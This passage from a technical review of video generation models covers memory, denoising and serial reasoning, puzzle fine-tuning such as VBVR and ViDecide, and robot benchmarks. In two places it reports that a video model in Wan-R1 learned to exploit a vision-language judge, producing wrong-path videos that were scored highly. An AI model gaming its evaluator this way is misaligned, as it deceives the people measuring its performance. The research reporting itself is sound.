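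The image generator then combines the references into one still picture for the shot, and a video model such as Wan 2.2 animates it. Anna can look the same in shots 2 and 12 even though the video model has kept nothing from shot 2. Her ageing happens off screen, but the language model reads it from the script and the image generator draws it. Neither her consistent appearance nor her ageing is evidence of static or dynamic memory in the video model.

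Later systems give the language model more to do. *InfinityStory* (2026) uses separate language-model agents to plan chapters, scenes and shots, including short linking shots in which characters enter or leave. The agent in *REEL* (2026) writes the prompt for each shot, chooses which stored material to use, reviews the result and decides what to keep.

*Long-Horizon Audio-Visual Generation for Persistent Stories and Interactive Worlds* (2026) describes an agent that stores a picture and a voice sample for each character, taken only from accepted shots. Excluding rejected shots should reduce drift.

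Some designs put the memory inside the video generator. *Agentic LongLive* (2026) stores material from earlier locations in a form that the generator can use directly, while a separate model, working from a written prompt, decides which location to recall. That model chose correctly on 94% of returns to a stored location, but this figure doesn't measure how closely the new shot matched the old one.

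*Memento* (2026) trains the generator itself to retrieve characters from memory. During training, the model has to reconstruct a character from the stored material as well as generate the next shot, which encourages it to keep the details that make the character recognisable. If its characters stay the same, that is in large part because the video model remembers them. The plot still comes from written captions, one for the whole story and one for each shot.

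## Can the way videos are generated support long chains of dependent steps?

When a video model generates all the frames together, it probably can't support very long chains of dependent steps. It runs its backbone tens of times for each clip, but these denoising steps don't seem to work like step-by-step reasoning. A maze route often settles within the first few steps, and later steps almost never turn a wrong answer into a right one. Adding more steps also doesn't help a model follow a longer chain of collisions. There is a mathematical argument for why, but it relies on assumptions that real models don't fully meet.

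### Looking at an unfinished video

Researchers can preview the finished video at any point during denoising. At noise level $t$, subtracting $t$ times the predicted velocity from the noisy grid $x_t$ cancels the noise and leaves an estimate of the clean video:

$$\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta(x_t, t)$$

The decoder turns this estimate into frames, which are blurry at first and get sharper as denoising goes on.

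Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used such previews in *Demystifying Video Reasoning* to argue that video models reason across denoising steps ("chain-of-steps") instead of across frames ("chain-of-frames"). They mainly tested VBVR-Wan2.2, the puzzle-trained version of Wan 2.2. In early previews of a maze, several routes appeared at once, and all but one then faded. In a game of noughts and crosses, the previews showed several squares marked as possible winning moves. The team checked 200 examples by hand and found overlapping candidates like these in 72% of them.

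These overlaps may come from averaging rather than search. At high noise, the network predicts an average over possible videos, so if it can't determine which route is right, it should produce a mixture of plausible routes. Wang and colleagues reply that ordinary blur has no clear structure, while these candidates are sensible answers to the task. But an average of a few sensible videos would also show sensible answers overlapping.

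They also tested the effect of adding noise during generation. Replacing the whole video with fresh noise at a single denoising step cut the model's puzzle score from 0.685 to below 0.3, while replacing one frame with noise at every step did much less damage. This is good evidence against a strict chain of frames, in which corrupting one frame should spoil every frame after it. It is weaker evidence for a chain of reasoning steps, because the first change erases all the progress made so far, which would harm any process that builds a picture gradually. The second change leaves neighbouring frames from which the network can rebuild the missing one.

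Another of their results suggests that the model doesn't need many denoising steps. When they combined VBVR-Wan2.2 with a version of Wan 2.2 that needs 4 denoising steps instead of 50, the score fell only to 0.605, still above the 0.371 of the original Wan 2.2, which didn't have the puzzle training. Some of the drop may come from the method of combining the models, which halved the weight of the puzzle training.

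Frames seem useful as working space. A variant that produced only a final image scored 0.581, compared with 0.619 for 5 frames, 0.663 for 17 and 0.685 for the usual 100 or so.

### How early a route settles

Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, used previews to find when a model's route through a maze stops changing. Their mazes come from Frozen Lake, a grid game in which an elf has to reach a gift without entering any lake squares. They measured the movement in each square of each preview, then compared this pattern with the one in the finished video. In Wan 2.2, the average similarity across 163 small mazes reached 0.93 (1 means identical) by step 5 of 40. HunyuanVideo-1.5 showed the same early rise.

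The route a video shows through a maze depends heavily on the random noise the model starts from. When Newman and colleagues added noise back to a partly finished video and let the model complete it again, the new route differed from the old one by at most 25% on their measure. Routes in videos that started from different noise differed by 68%. The starting noise contains no information about the maze, so a model that reliably worked out the solution should depend on it much less. Part of the variation arises because some mazes have several valid routes, but most starts on large mazes failed. A randomly chosen start succeeded 40.7% of the time on 4×4 mazes and 1.8% on 10×10 mazes.

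Early settling lets software preview many starts for a few steps, score them and finish only the best. With the computation needed for ten full videos, it can preview 73 starts and finish one. In tests that allowed two finished videos per maze, this method raised success on 10×10 mazes from 9.9% to 19.7%. Part of the improvement comes from the separate scoring program, which is given the positions of the elf, gift and lakes and favours previews in which the elf ends near the gift and stays off the lakes.

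Long routes were much harder than short ones, while the number of lakes made almost no difference. Even with the best starts, fewer than 10% of attempts succeeded when the route was 13 moves or longer. Newman and colleagues suspect that a five-second clip is too short for the elf to walk that far, so they used the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next, for up to three clips. On routes of 10 to 13 moves, success rose from 7.3% with ten ordinary attempts to 67.3% with previews and chained clips. The second method could use up to three times as much computation. On longer routes, it succeeded only 14.6% of the time.

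Clip length can't be the whole problem, because HunyuanVideo-1.5 also generated five-second clips but almost never solved routes longer than nine moves. The version tested used only 8 denoising steps, which may have made it worse at following the rules.

Wan 2.2 also failed on some very short routes. In four mazes, Newman and colleagues put a lake between the elf and a nearby gift, so the elf had to take a detour of four or five moves. Only 6% of attempts succeeded, and in the most common failure, the elf walked straight through the lake. On a longer detour of eight moves, the gift slid towards the elf in most failures. The model could generate the right result, but it often did so by changing the maze.

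### Do later steps correct mistakes?

Wang and colleagues report that VBVR-Wan2.2 sometimes corrects its output during denoising. In one example, early previews of a bouncing ball showed four possible end points, and later ones showed only the correct one. In another, early previews showed the wrong number of rotated cubes, and later ones showed the right number. These are selected examples, so they show that such corrections can happen but not how often.

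He and colleagues used four open models, including VBVR-Wan2.2, to generate videos for 117 problems from VGI-Bench, and decoded previews at steps 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 20 and 40. For each pair of neighbouring previews, they recorded whether the visible solution had changed.

| Steps compared | Unreadable | Unchanged | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to a different wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
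| 1 and 2 | 69.2% | 17.9% | 2.6% | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| 2 and 3 | 41.9% | 49.6% | 0.9% | 0% | 7.7% |
| 3 and 4 | 22.2% | 70.1% | 0% | 0.9% | 6.8% |
| 4 and 10 | 6.8% | 69.2% | 0.9% | 0% | 23.1% |
| 10 and 20 | 0% | 75.2% | 0% | 0% | 24.8% |
| 20 and 40 | 0% | 90.6% | 0% | 0% | 9.4% |

With 117 problems, 0.9% is one problem. In 702 comparisons, the models therefore corrected a wrong solution twice, changed a correct solution to a wrong one five times, and replaced one wrong solution with another about 95 times.

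The correction rate is low partly because these models solve few of the problems, so most changes would lead to another wrong answer even if denoising were a decent search. A fairer measure would be the share of correct final videos that had a wrong solution earlier in denoising. If only ten of the 117 videos ended up right, two corrections would be a fifth of them.

In these results, about a quarter of solutions changed between steps 10 and 20, so solutions don't always settle as early as they do in small mazes. The maze study's measure is less sensitive to small changes, and VGI-Bench covers a much wider range of tasks. Newman and colleagues also found that previews after 10 or 15 steps worked better on larger mazes. So denoising can revise an answer fairly late, but these revisions rarely make it correct.

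### Five balls in a box

A direct test would vary the length of a chain of dependent events while keeping the pictures equally simple. Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues ran such a test in *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models* (July 2026), using simulated balls that bounce around a square box without friction. The model receives the first five frames and must generate the rest. With five balls, every collision changes where the balls go next, so later collisions depend on earlier ones. Their selection rule guarantees at least five collisions between balls in a 33-frame video and at least eight in a 49-frame one.

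A video with one ball is the control. The ball still bounces off the walls, but a formula can give its position at any later time without computing each bounce. If length alone made long videos hard, the control should also get harder as the video gets longer.

The team trained models from scratch on 20,000 videos for each setting. Some generated all the frames together, and others generated them in time order. The main measure is local error. For each generated frame, software goes back five frames in the same video, reads the balls' positions and speeds, runs the true simulator forward and measures how far the generated balls are from the simulated positions. The box is 10 units wide and each ball is 1.4 units across. These are the errors for models with 217 million parameters.

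| Video length | Five balls, frames together | Five balls, time order | One ball, frames together | One ball, time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 frames | 0.799 | 0.664 | 0.220 | 0.201 |
| 49 frames | 1.055 | 0.739 | 0.246 | 0.220 |

With five balls, doubling the video's length raised the error by 32% when the model generated all the frames together and by 11% when it generated them in time order. With one ball, the two methods gave similar results. Diaz Chao and colleagues call the five-ball difference the seriality gap. In the worse videos, balls pass through each other, split in two or swap colours.

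Generating in smaller blocks narrowed the gap. In 49-frame videos, a larger model with 867 million parameters had an error of 0.883 when it generated all the frames together. The error fell to 0.716 when it generated three latent frames at a time (each covers four video frames), 0.620 with two and 0.607 with one. Generating one latent frame at a time also took about 18% less computation than generating them all together, so the improvement didn't come from using more computation.

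More denoising steps reduced the error only up to a point. For the larger model generating all 49 frames together, the error fell from 0.991 with 10 steps to 0.931 with 20 and 0.883 with 50, then rose to 0.889 with 100 and 0.916 with 200.

Adding layers helped more than making each layer wider. Among three models of roughly 150 million parameters that generated all the frames together, the error was 1.466 with 10 layers, 1.420 with 20 and 1.172 with 30. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so a deeper network can carry out more dependent operations in one run. The advantage mostly disappeared beyond 30 layers. A 60-layer model with 430 million parameters did no better than a wider 30-layer model with 488 million.

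The advantage of time order also appeared across three separate training runs, with larger training batches, and in models that started from a pretrained version of Wan. But local error only measures whether each short stretch of video obeys the laws of motion, so a video can have low local error and still end with the balls in the wrong places.

Even the models that generated in time order predicted the balls' true positions poorly. In the 49-frame videos with five balls, the larger model misplaced the balls by an average of 2.55 units when generating in time order and 2.87 units when generating everything together. Two random positions in the box would be about 4.5 units apart. Some drift is unavoidable because collisions magnify small errors, so the team relies on local error. Generating in time order made the motion more consistent, but the models still did not come close to predicting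 the outcome.

On this measure, the two models also differ in the one-ball control. At 49 frames, the model that generated everything together was an average of 1.42 units from the true position, compared with 0.47 for the one that worked in time order. Working in time order therefore has some advantage even without a chain of collisions between balls, so the seriality gap may not come only from dependent events.

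### Why extra steps may add so little

Suppose the opening frames leave only one possible future, as they do in the ball videos. The ideal prediction then has only one video to average over, so it points straight at that video:

$$v = \frac{x_t - x_0}{t}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x_0 = x_t - t\,v$$

If one value in the video should be 0.2, the noise is 1.0 and $t$ is 0.5, then the noisy value is 0.6 and the ideal velocity is 0.8. Subtracting $t$ times the velocity from the noisy value gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, the correct value. The same calculation works at every noise level above zero, including pure noise. An ideal network's first preview would therefore already be the finished video, and every later step would give the same result.

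A single run of the backbone would therefore have to work out all the collisions. Diaz Chao and colleagues use two terms from the theory of computation to show why this is a problem for long chains.

TC0 is the set of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, however large the problem gets. The layers can get wider as the problem grows, within limits. Each unit switches on if enough of its inputs are on. Adding up a long list of numbers, for example, is in TC0. Most current video models use a transformer as their backbone, and transformers have a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, everything a transformer can compute in one run is in TC0.

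P-complete problems are ones that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time but that seem to need many steps in sequence. A fast way to split any one of them among many processors would lead to a fast way to split every problem that ordinary computers can solve efficiently. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Some problems about colliding balls are P-complete, because a suitable arrangement of balls can act like the logic gates of a computer.

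The argument then takes three steps:

1. Suppose a diffusion model with a fixed number of layers makes ideal predictions for every system of colliding balls.
2. One run of its backbone would then be enough to find the answer, so the problem would be in TC0.
3. P-complete problems are almost certainly not in TC0, so no such model can exist.

Generating in time order avoids this limit, because a longer video requires more runs, each of which builds on the frames before it.

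### How far the argument reaches

The proof assumes ideal predictions, which a backbone won't make if it can't work out the collisions in one run. The proof therefore doesn't rule out that later steps could build on rough results from earlier ones and still reach the right video, and the improvement between 10 and 50 steps shows that later steps help somewhat. However, training does little to encourage this. The network's training inputs are mixtures of noise and the true video, never its own half-finished answers, so it isn't trained to produce intermediate results that the next step can use.

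Diaz Chao and colleagues say that their conclusion also holds for approximate predictions if the errors are small enough. They rely for this on *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), an earlier paper with three of the same authors. Its theorem on diffusion models applies only when the backbone is well trained and the output size stays fixed, whereas a longer video is a larger output. The extension to real models is therefore less secure than the basic result.

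The proof also assumes that only one future is possible, but most prompts allow many, and the model needs several denoising steps to settle on one. Diaz Chao and colleagues ran a preliminary test with less predictable futures, changing a ball's speed at random whenever it hit a wall. They scored only the stretches between wall hits, where the motion is still predictable. In 49-frame videos, the error was 1.447 when the model generated all the frames together and 0.727 when it generated them in time order, a wider gap than before. The problem therefore seems to persist even when the future is somewhat uncertain.

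Another assumption is that the frames show the full state of the scene, but in everyday video they often don't. A few frames of the ball videos are enough to determine every position and speed. When someone opens a drawer in a kitchen video, though, more than one future is possible because the earlier frames didn't show what was inside.

The theorem is about chains that can grow without limit, so it doesn't imply that a 30-layer network must fail after eight collisions, or that a large commercial model can't handle every chain likely to come up in a 30-second clip. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* also points out that typical cases may be easier than the worst ones. Only experiments can show where the limit lies for a particular model, and the ball experiments tested models with fewer than a billion parameters.

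### Why depth didn't help with the Rubik's Cube

Guo and colleagues found the opposite effect of depth in their Rubik's Cube study. They trained networks of three shapes, each with about 95 million parameters, on 1 million videos. Among models that generated one latent frame at a time, the one with 10 wide layers got 37.2% of frames right, compared with 24.3% for the one with 14 layers and 3.7% for the one with 22 narrow layers.

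The simplest explanation is that these models already got their sequential steps from generating frames in time order. They produced 20 latent frames for nine turns, so each run of the backbone had to cover only about half a turn. In the ball experiments, depth helped models that generated all the frames together. The cube models that worked this way got less than 1% of frames right with every shape, so their results are weak evidence on whether depth helps.

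The cube may also need less network depth than the number of turns suggests. Because the network receives all the turns in advance, it can combine turns one and two into a single rearrangement, turns three and four into another, and so on, then keep combining the results in pairs. Nine turns need only four rounds, and 20 turns need five. That fits the near-perfect results of the study's small bidirectional colour network, which has only six layers. This shortcut doesn't work for the balls, because which balls collide next depends on the result of the last collision.

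Training time is another possible cause, because deep networks can be slower to train. The cube comparison also used only one training run for each shape. The ball models trained on 12.8 million videos, counting repeats. Training both shapes for longer on both tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

### Where the extra steps could come from

The most direct way to support longer chains is a deeper backbone, but it makes every denoising step take more computation, and going beyond 30 layers helped little in the ball experiments. Chaining clips, as Newman and colleagues did, also adds dependent steps, and amounts to generating in time order with very large blocks. An outside planner, like the one in *CollabVR*, can also supply the steps.

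Diaz Chao and colleagues also suggest training the denoising steps to produce intermediate results that later steps can use, instead of training every step only to predict the final video. They leave the design of such a method open.

Generating in time order works well for the balls because each event depends on earlier ones, but many puzzles aren't like that. In a branching maze, the right first turn depends on which branch leads to the exit, and a person might find it by tracing back from the end. A model that generates in time order has to choose the first turn before generating any later frames, so it has to do most of the search while producing the first few frames, and it can't change them afterward. Generating all the frames together at least lets the exit influence the first move.

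*ViDecide* found that time order can still help with some puzzles, especially when the hard part is keeping track of the pieces. For a maze, a model could generate frames that show trial routes and dead ends before moving the elf. The search would then happen in time order, with each attempt visible to later ones.

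## Can further training make video models plan reliably?

Even at 95% accuracy per step, a video model would complete only about 36% of 20-step tasks if its errors were independent. To complete 90% of them, it would need about 99.5% accuracy per step. Models trained with the best methods of late 2026 come fairly close to this on some of the puzzles they were trained on. But the gains shrink quickly on unfamiliar kinds of task, and so far no video model is reliable across a broad range of tasks.

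### A million practice videos

*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (VBVR, 2026) tested the simplest remedy, training on example puzzles. The suite contains 150 kinds of visual puzzle, each with a program that generates new examples and their solution videos. The training set has 10,000 clips for each of 100 kinds, one million in total. The tests use new examples from 50 of the kinds used in training and examples from the 50 kinds left out.

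Programs score the videos from 0 to 1 and give partial credit. In one puzzle, a dot must fetch a key and take it to the matching door. Collecting the key earns 35% of the score, and reaching the door earns only 25%. The scores below are for the open model Wan 2.2 after different amounts of fine-tuning. Because they include partial credit, they are not success rates.

| Training clips | Practised puzzles | New kinds of puzzle |
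|---|---|---|
| None | 0.412 | 0.329 |
| 100,000 | 0.701 | 0.545 |
| 200,000 | 0.767 | 0.611 |
| 500,000 | 0.760 | 0.610 |
| People, for comparison | 0.960 | 0.988 |

Both scores rose a lot up to about 200,000 clips, then leveled off. The scaling runs used at most 500,000 clips, half of the full set, but the curve gives little reason to expect much improvement from the other half.

The extra clips all came from the same 100 kinds of puzzle, so the plateau doesn't rule out gains from more variety. *VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) doubled the total number of kinds to 300 and trained on 250 of them. On a new and harder test, this raised Wan 2.2's score from 0.157 to 0.808 on kinds it had trained on and from 0.207 to 0.532 on kinds it hadn't. The earlier VBVR-trained model already scored 0.486 on that second set, so the added variety brought only a small gain there.

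Variety seems to have helped more on seven outside benchmarks. On V-ReasonBench, for example, Wan 2.2 scored 10.2 without puzzle training, 18.1 with VBVR and 38.2 with VBVR-Pro. On RISE-Video, the three scores were 62.8, 65.9 and 66.2. Most of the seven use a vision-language model as judge, a method Xu and colleagues themselves criticise. When they had six such models judge the same videos twice, between 55% and 93% of the scores changed, though never by more than 0.22 on a 0-to-1 scale.

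### What carries over to realistic tasks

He et al. tested transfer more directly. They sorted the realistic tasks in VGI-Bench by how closely their structure resembled that of VBVR's training puzzles, then compared three VBVR-trained models with the models they started from. Each cell shows the score out of 100 before and after training.

| Model | Similar tasks | Partly similar tasks | Unlike tasks |
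|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 15.3 → 55.8 | 17.8 → 34.9 | 29.2 → 35.4 |
| Wan 2.1 | 11.3 → 25.1 | 17.0 → 20.2 | 25.6 → 22.0 |
| LTX-2.3 | 15.0 → 24.1 | 18.2 → 23.6 | 15.5 → 19.2 |

The results in the first column are encouraging because the training puzzles are simple drawings, while the test pictures look like photographs. But Wan 2.2 gained 40.5 points on similar tasks and 6.2 on dissimilar ones, where Wan 2.1 got slightly worse. Across all the tasks, Wan 2.2 improved most on those that need planning, from 10.4 to 44.1. On tasks that depend on the order and timing of events, its score fell from 37.0 to 25.8.

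Some of the improvement comes from the model making fewer unwanted changes to the scene. In a task about untying a knot, VBVR training raised Wan 2.2's score for following the rules from 0.02 to 0.34, while its success rate hardly changed. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* describes the same effect. When asked to delete one marked symbol, Sora 2 also rearranged the others, whereas the trained Wan model changed nothing else. Training also lowered a standard measure of movement in Wan's ordinary videos from 0.53 to 0.41, which may help explain the loss on tasks about timing. Planning requires this kind of control, since a model can't solve a maze if it moves the walls, but a model can have this control and still be unable to plan.

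### Longer routes and longer videos

In *Thinking in Frames*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on short problems prepares a model for longer ones. They fine-tuned a 5-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2 on mazes from 3×3 to 6×6. It then solved 96% of new mazes of those sizes, 90% of 7×7 mazes and 80% of 8×8 mazes. When the route was longer than any in training, it solved only 42% of 6×6 mazes and 32% of 8×8 mazes. A vision-language model fine-tuned on the same mazes, with coordinates supplied, solved none of the mazes with these longer routes.

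Increasing the number of generated frames from the model's usual 81 to 121 raised its success on larger mazes and longer routes. At 141 frames, success on longer routes fell but stayed above its level at 81. The drop probably occurred because the network's way of numbering frames doesn't work well for videos much longer than those it trained on.

Li and colleagues compare this gain to a language model thinking for longer. But a long route may not fit into a short clip, as in Newman and colleagues' mazes. Li and colleagues partly tested this by fixing the number of frames per move. Going from five to nine frames per move still helped on long routes, so fitting the route into the clip isn't the only benefit. But smaller movements between frames may just be easier to generate correctly. In a few longer videos, the icon backed out of a wrong turn, which no training video showed, but these are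 selected examples.

Their other task was the tangram, in which seven flat pieces must fill an outline. When the pieces only had to slide into place, the model filled 68.0% of outlines from its training set and 60.8% of new ones. When they also had to rotate, it filled 22.4% of each. Extra frames brought no significant gain, even when the pieces only had to slide. The main difficulty seems to be keeping each piece's shape, and every additional frame could distort it. An image editor with four times as many parameters, fine-tuned to produce only the finished picture, did better on new outlines, filling 76.0% when the pieces only had to slide and 43.2% when they also had to rotate.

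### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The calculation at the start of this section assumes that errors are independent, but when a model generates frames in time order, one error makes the next more likely. During training the model is usually given correct earlier frames, so the slightly wrong frames it generates itself are unlike its training inputs, which adds to drift.

*S2PD* (Hu, Olmeda Reino and Tewari, 2026) divides denoising into two phases to limit drift. The model first works through the video block by block in time order, reducing the noise in each block only to level 0.6. Once every block has reached that level, the model denoises the whole video together. The first phase determines what happens in the video, using the sequential computation that long chains of steps need, and the second fills in the details.

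The test used games for which a program can generate endless new training videos. A ten-second video contains about 60 moves, and software counted the invalid ones. The middle column below is for a method that finishes each stretch of video before starting the next and adds a little noise back to the finished stretch to reduce drift.

| Invalid moves per video | All frames together | Time order throughout | S2PD |
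|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 51.0 | 6.8 | 12.3 |
| Fifteen puzzle (sliding tiles) | 59.1 | 7.3 | 12.7 |
| 2048 (merging tiles) | 47.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Snake | 47.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Rubik's Cube | 46.1 | 31.1 | 22.0 |

Both methods that use time order break far fewer rules than joint generation, and neither is consistently better than the other. S2PD has clearer advantages in speed and reduced flicker. Drift leads to more broken rules when the S2PD model finishes each block before starting the next, without adding noise back. In one comparison, invalid moves per video rose from 13.3 to 26.3 in chess and from 1.0 to 2.7 in 2048.

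Hu and colleagues conclude that models that generate all frames together still can't follow such rules when trained on more data. Although their data was unlimited, each game model had only 133 million parameters and trained for about 12 hours on four Nvidia H100 chips, so a much larger model might do better.

An average of 0.9 invalid moves per video is still high for a long task. If errors are independent, only about 40% of these videos would have no invalid moves. These tests also check only whether moves are legal, and a model can make legal chess moves without planning ahead.

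### Rewarding correct videos

Fine-tuning on solution videos teaches a model to imitate them. Reinforcement learning instead has the model generate several videos for each problem, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to mazes, Sokoban and FlowFree, a puzzle in which the player joins dots of the same colour with paths that fill the board. Its method, VideoRLVR, scores the videos with programs that check whether they follow the rules.

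Imitation alone sometimes stopped helping or worsened results on harder puzzles, while rewards based on checking the game's rules raised success in all three games. Partial credit was especially useful where success was rare, since a model that always fails learns nothing from a pass-or-fail score. However, VideoRLVR's success measure is lenient. According to Zhang and colleagues, it scores mazes and FlowFree by the last frame alone, and a Sokoban video can count as a success even if up to half of its moves are invalid.

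A vision-language model can replace the rule checker, but the video model may learn to exploit its scoring mistakes. In *Wan-R1* (2026), a video model trained this way produced videos in which the agent moved smoothly along the wrong path, and the vision-language model gave them high scores.

Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward, starting from the same puzzle-trained model and using the same 50,000 problems.

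| Further training | All puzzles | Unpractised puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.470 | 0.300 |
| More imitation | 0.503 | 0.328 |
| Reward from a vision-language model | 0.508 | 0.345 |
| Reward from rule checkers | 0.548 | 0.377 |

Rule checkers worked best, but the gain was modest. One reason may be that each video gets a single score. If 19 moves were right and the twentieth was wrong, a low score counts against all 20.

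### Training on individual moves

Zhang and colleagues designed ViDecide, published in November 2026, around this problem. They fine-tuned the 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2 on FlowFree, Sokoban, six planning puzzles from VBVR, and block-moving tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. They report strict success rates. When a VBVR prompt requires the shortest solution, an unnecessary move also counts as a failure.

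The first change is to generate frames in time order and let the model's output determine when the video ends. For puzzles, the model generates four frames at a time. Every training video ends with a few frames that show the solved puzzle inside a red border, and the model learns to generate this border when it has finished. The software ends the video once at least 70% of the border pixels are red. With joint generation, the video's length is fixed in advance.

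Together, these two features raised average strict success by 48.2 points over joint generation. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the stop frame's effect separately. Most of the gain seems to come from making legal moves more often. With joint generation, 98.2% of Sokoban videos ended with every box on its target, but only 50.8% reached that point through legal moves alone. In the other videos that reached the goal, boxes vanished or reappeared, or the player split in two. With generation in time order, 83.5% reached the goal, and 83.0% reached it legally.

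The second change gives more of the training to high noise levels, where the model settles the next move. If the ordinary schedule would pick noise level $t'$, the new one uses

$$t = \frac{s\,t'}{1 + (s-1)\,t'}$$

With $s = 10$, a noise level of 0.5 becomes 0.91. This setting raised average success by 37.0 points compared with no shift ($s = 1$), but by only 3 to 5 points on the puzzles compared with Wan 2.2's default of $s = 5$. On the robot tasks, success rose from 33.3% to 73.9%, but about half of this gain came from better pictures. The share of videos whose first error was a visual defect, such as a distorted arm, fell from 30.7% to 10.7%.

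The third change, Corrective Fine-tuning, trains the model on the moves that went wrong:

1. The model attempts the training puzzles, and a rule checker finds the first error in each failed video.
2. The software returns to a point shortly before the error, and the model generates four new continuations.
3. If a continuation solves the puzzle, the software finds the first place where it differs from the failed video.
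4. Training pairs the random noise that produced the failed move with the successful move, so that the same noise becomes more likely to produce a good move.

The last step uses Newman and colleagues' finding in mazes that a video's starting noise strongly affects the route it shows. The table gives strict success rates for models trained at $s = 10$.

| Method | FlowFree | Sokoban | Six VBVR puzzles | Robot blocks | Average |
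|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All frames together | 1.1% | 50.8% | 22.3% | 42.6% | 29.2% |
| S2PD | 68.1% | 75.7% | 64.5% | 62.9% | 67.8% |
| Time order with stop frame | 77.9% | 83.0% | 74.8% | 73.9% | 77.4% |
| The same after correction | 84.4% | 90.8% | 82.2% | 78.0% | 83.8% |

Standard fine-tuning with Wan's default schedule averages 23.3%. Adding time order and the stop frame raises the average to about 64%, changing the noise schedule then raises it to about 77%, and adding correction raises it to 83.8%. The S2PD results come from Zhang and colleagues' own version of S2PD.

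Small improvements in accuracy per move can greatly raise the success rate on long puzzles. On hard Sokoban puzzles that need 16 to 31 moves, correction raised success from 50.0% to 78.2%. If errors are independent and a typical solution takes 23 moves, that corresponds to a rise in accuracy per move from about 97% to 99%.

A simpler method, which trains the model on whole videos in which it solved the puzzle, came close to Corrective Fine-tuning on the ordinary tests. It scored 83.2% on FlowFree and 90.1% on Sokoban, but only 61.6% on hard Sokoban. VideoRLVR's form of reinforcement learning slightly lowered scores on all four ordinary tests.

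Training the model on correct solutions from a puzzle-solving program, instead of the model's own corrections, cut FlowFree success to 48.2%, well below where it started. The model often stopped too early or broke a path. Zhang and colleagues think these solutions are too unlike what the model would generate itself, so learning them disrupts its other abilities.

The method therefore depends on the model succeeding some of the time. The model solved 96.1% of FlowFree boards within four attempts before correction and 97.4% afterwards, so on that game correction mainly made existing ability more reliable. On hard Sokoban, the share solved within four attempts rose from 73.8% to 88.6%, which suggests that correction also helped the model solve puzzles it couldn't solve before.

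### Commercial models on the same puzzles

Without training on these puzzles, Seedance 2.5 solved none of 20 FlowFree boards, 1 of 20 Sokoban puzzles, 6 of 30 VBVR puzzles and 2 of 30 robot tasks. Veo 3.1 solved one Sokoban puzzle and nothing else. Zhang and colleagues reviewed these videos by hand and accepted unnecessary moves and minor errors, a looser standard than they used for their own videos.

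The samples are small, so a model that solves 14% of FlowFree boards on average would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 20. Veo 3.1 also generates only eight seconds at a time, which may be too short for some solutions. These results show that the commercial models can't reliably solve such puzzles from a prompt, but not how Seedance would compare with ViDecide if it were also trained on thousands of examples.

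### How far the skill extends

ViDecide's models can solve some puzzles larger than any they trained on. The Sokoban training puzzles had up to three boxes, and the corrected model solved 74% of new puzzles with four boxes and 54% with five. On 9×9 FlowFree boards, one size larger than in training, it solved 38%. Joint generation solved at most 2% of each set. The FlowFree solutions were longer than every training video, so the model can't have chosen when to stop by copying a fixed clip length.

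On the larger FlowFree boards, the model broke a rule in only about 10% of videos before correction. Most failed videos followed the rules but left the board unfinished. The ability to follow the rules therefore carried over to the larger boards better than the ability to find a solution.

New layouts were harder. One test had four places for blocks, arranged in a square, while the same task in training had three. The robot model's training had included the square layout, but only in a different task. It solved 36% of these problems, compared with 14% for joint generation, and correction lowered its score to 32%. On a version of the Tower of Hanoi with the same square layout, it solved 18%, against 16% for joint generation. Each set has only 50 problems, so the second difference is one problem, which is too small to be meaningful. Corrected models broke rules no more often on the new layouts,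 but training on their own videos had introduced more visual defects.

These results also come from four specialized models, one for FlowFree, one for Sokoban, one shared by the six VBVR puzzles, and one for the robot tasks. The models trained broadly on VBVR and VBVR-Pro solved only 11.3% and 7.7% of the same six puzzles, even with the looser scoring. Zhang and colleagues trained the models separately to keep their comparisons clean, and plan to train one model on more varied data. It is unknown whether that model would be as reliable.

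Given the first picture and the rules, Claude Opus 5.5, a general language model, wrote out correct moves for 198 of 200 FlowFree and Sokoban puzzles, including the hard sets. ViDecide solved between 66% and 90% of each set, though its task was harder in one respect because it had to draw every intermediate position without an error. ViDecide also beat Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open language model, on all four sets. Still, someone who only wanted the solution would have no reason to use a video model.

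Corrective Fine-tuning also needs a checker that can find the first wrong move. A coding agent was able to write the checkers for ViDecide because the puzzles have exact rules and the software can read every position from the picture. Open-ended tasks such as tidying a kitchen have no exact rules. Zhang and colleagues suggest using learned checkers or vision-language models for these tasks, but the smooth wrong turns in *Wan-R1* show how a video model could learn to make mistakes that such checkers accept.

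## Do generated plans work when a robot or software agent acts on them?

Generated video can help a robot decide where to go and where to look, and researchers can use it to rank robot-control programs fairly well. In the broadest controlled comparison, it helped much less with handling objects. Some of the most capable robots built on video models don't generate any video while they work, so their results are evidence that training on video helps, not that generated plans work.

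In robotics, a policy is the program that picks a robot's next action. A video model can provide a policy with a visual example of success, predict the results of candidate actions, or simulate the real world for training.

### Robot videos that only have to look right

Deng, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World*, gave 25 models pictures of robots and asked for videos of the robots doing particular jobs. Their benchmark, RBench, has 650 such requests, 50 of which test long-horizon planning with jobs that require several actions in a set order. Vision-language models check each video for missing actions, actions in the wrong order and objects that move without being touched. The score runs from 0 to 1 and also includes visual quality, so a score of 0.57 doesn't mean that 57% of the videos succeeded.

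| Model | Long-horizon planning | Average of all nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 0.570 | 0.584 |
| Hailuo v2 | 0.545 | 0.565 |
| Veo 3 | 0.530 | 0.563 |
| Kling 2.6 Pro | 0.530 | 0.534 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.514 | 0.607 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 0.496 | 0.464 |
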